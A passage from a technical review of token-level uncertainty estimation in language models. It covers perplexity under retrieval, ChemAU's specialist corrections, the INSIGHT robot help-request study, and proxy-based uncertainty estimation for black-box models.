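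When a model answers from retrieved passages, low perplexity can stop being a sign that the answer is supported. Ansari and Agrahari first gave models adequate passages, and perplexity detected inserted unsupported details with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, even after they matched supported and unsupported answers for length. They then supplied only the top-ranked passage and let unsupported answers arise naturally. The AUROC dropped to 0.285 for Gemma on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen on SQuAD, which means unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than supported ones. The models had often filled the gap from memory with fluent, high-probability text. The Qwen figure rests on only seven supported answers and has a wide margin of error, but in both cases adding a second passage raised the AUROC to about 0.75.

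False passages are worse than missing ones. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that false passages made both models it tested more confident in wrong answers, so a system that searches again whenever confidence is low would tend to stop after finding a misleading document.

Some systems use Dirichlet scores to judge how well each document supports the next token. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies softplus to the top logits and adds 1 to get positive Dirichlet parameters, then computes the expected entropy, much as LogTokU computes its aleatoric uncertainty. Softplus removes the problem of negative logits, but when the logits are large, the score, like LogTokU's, barely separates a near-certain token from an even split.

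### Calling a specialist during reasoning

ChemAU applies the same scheme to chemistry problems. A general model writes its reasoning in steps, and the system scores them in order, using each step's position and least likely token. When a step's score exceeds the threshold, a small model trained on chemistry checks the facts in that step and supplies corrections. The general model then continues from the corrected step, so the mistake doesn't carry over into later calculations.

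Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on the chemistry questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 27.4 to 53.6 per cent with LLaMA-3 8B as the general model. The specialist model alone scored 11.3 per cent, so the two models together did better than either one by itself.

When Liu and colleagues kept the uncertainty trigger but had the general model correct itself instead of consulting the specialist, accuracy fell by up to about 16 points, so much of the gain comes from the specialist's knowledge. Replacing their uncertainty score with the minimum token probability lowered accuracy by up to 9.7 points, so the choice of signal also matters. They did not compare the system with one that consults the specialist at every step, so the trigger may mainly save computation, and constant consultation might be at least as accurate.

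ChemAU can correct the confusion between ferricyanide and ferrocyanide because the wrong name starts with a fairly low probability. If that probability had been high, ChemAU would have accepted the first step and calculated the wrong molar mass from it.

In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate token uncertainty in mathematical reasoning by making small random changes to the model's weights during generation. This is closer to the Bayesian idea of comparing several versions of a model, and they report that the resulting scores can improve answers. But the method needs more than the ordinary logits of one unmodified model.

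### Asking a person to help a robot

Some robots run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into tokens that encode movements. Like language models, these models assign probabilities to tokens. The robot can fail gradually, for instance by drifting away from the object it should grasp. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested whether the token probabilities show when the robot needs help.

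The experiment used a robot arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. Entropy, negative log-probability and LogTokU's two uncertainties were computed for every movement token. A small neural network with about 300,000 parameters took the sequence of scores for each step and determined whether the robot should ask for help. It was trained on steps that an expert had labelled by whether the planned movement would advance the task.

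The baseline was a single entropy threshold, set on labelled data so that the robot would miss at most 20 per cent of the steps where it needed help. In the table, precision is the share of the robot's requests for help that were justified, and recall is the share of those steps at which it asked.

| Conditions | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | INSIGHT | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
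| Familiar | Entropy threshold | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| New objects and positions | INSIGHT | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| New objects and positions | Entropy threshold | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

In familiar conditions the threshold met its guarantee, missing 18 per cent of the steps, but two thirds of its requests were unnecessary. INSIGHT caught nearly as many steps with far fewer requests. As with HALT, a trained network that reads the whole sequence extracts more information from token scores than a single average does. In new conditions INSIGHT missed 57 per cent of the steps. The threshold missed 25 per cent, because its guarantee holds only if the new data resemble the data used to set it.

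The training labels also affect how often the robot asks for help. With the network trained on expert labels, it asked at 47 per cent of steps in failed attempts and 5 per cent in successful ones. With a second network, trained only on whether each attempt succeeded, it asked at 11 and 1 per cent, and its first request in a failed attempt came about two steps later than with the first network. The earlier, more frequent requests suit a robot that could hurt someone, while the second network is better when the supervisor is busy.

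These figures describe only the signal. Nobody stepped in when the robot asked for help, so the experiment does not show how many attempts a person could have rescued. The network also received all four scores together, so it is unclear whether LogTokU's two uncertainties added anything to entropy and log-probability. The network might recognise a confident error, here a wrong movement with no sign of hesitation, if similar patterns preceded failures in its training data. However, the low recall in new conditions suggests that such patterns do not transfer well.

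### A proxy for hidden logits

Methods that need logits or hidden states cannot run directly on commercial services that return only text. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* proposes training a small open model, the proxy, to imitate the model behind the service.

1. Send the hidden model about 100 prompts, half of them from the subject area of interest and half from general conversation. Sample several responses to each and keep those that agree best with one another, about 1,000 in all.
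2. Train the proxy to predict these responses token by token. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the proxy's responses from the hidden model's, and the proxy also learns to fool it. Training ends when the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.
3. For a new question, obtain one answer from the hidden model and feed it through the proxy, which assigns logits to every token of that answer without writing anything itself.
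4. Compute LogTokU's scores from the proxy's logits.

After training, each answer needs only one request to the hidden model and one pass through a much smaller proxy, which in the main tests was a LLaMA-3 model with 3 billion parameters.

Training the small model to imitate the hidden one adds little. It raised the AUROC for GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA from 0.778 to 0.808, and the gains for two other hidden models were 0.021 and 0.025. Most of the signal therefore comes from a small model's output on the text, and someone with limited time could skip the first two steps. A larger proxy was no better, since the trained version with 8 billion parameters scored 0.780 on LLaMA-2-70B's answers and the one with 3 billion scored 0.802.

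In the first step, Cui and colleagues keep the answers that agree best, which discards much of the disagreement that would have revealed doubt. If the hidden model makes a confident error, repeating the same false answer every time, the proxy learns to give that answer a high probability too. A proxy that imitates the hidden model less closely may catch the error, but it will also raise false alarms about facts that only the larger model has learned.

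The paper evaluates the proxy only as a detector, not for steering. A proxy could trigger a search, a warning or a second request once part of an answer has arrived. It cannot change how the hidden model samples tokens, so only those who run the model can use LogTokU's decoding scheme.
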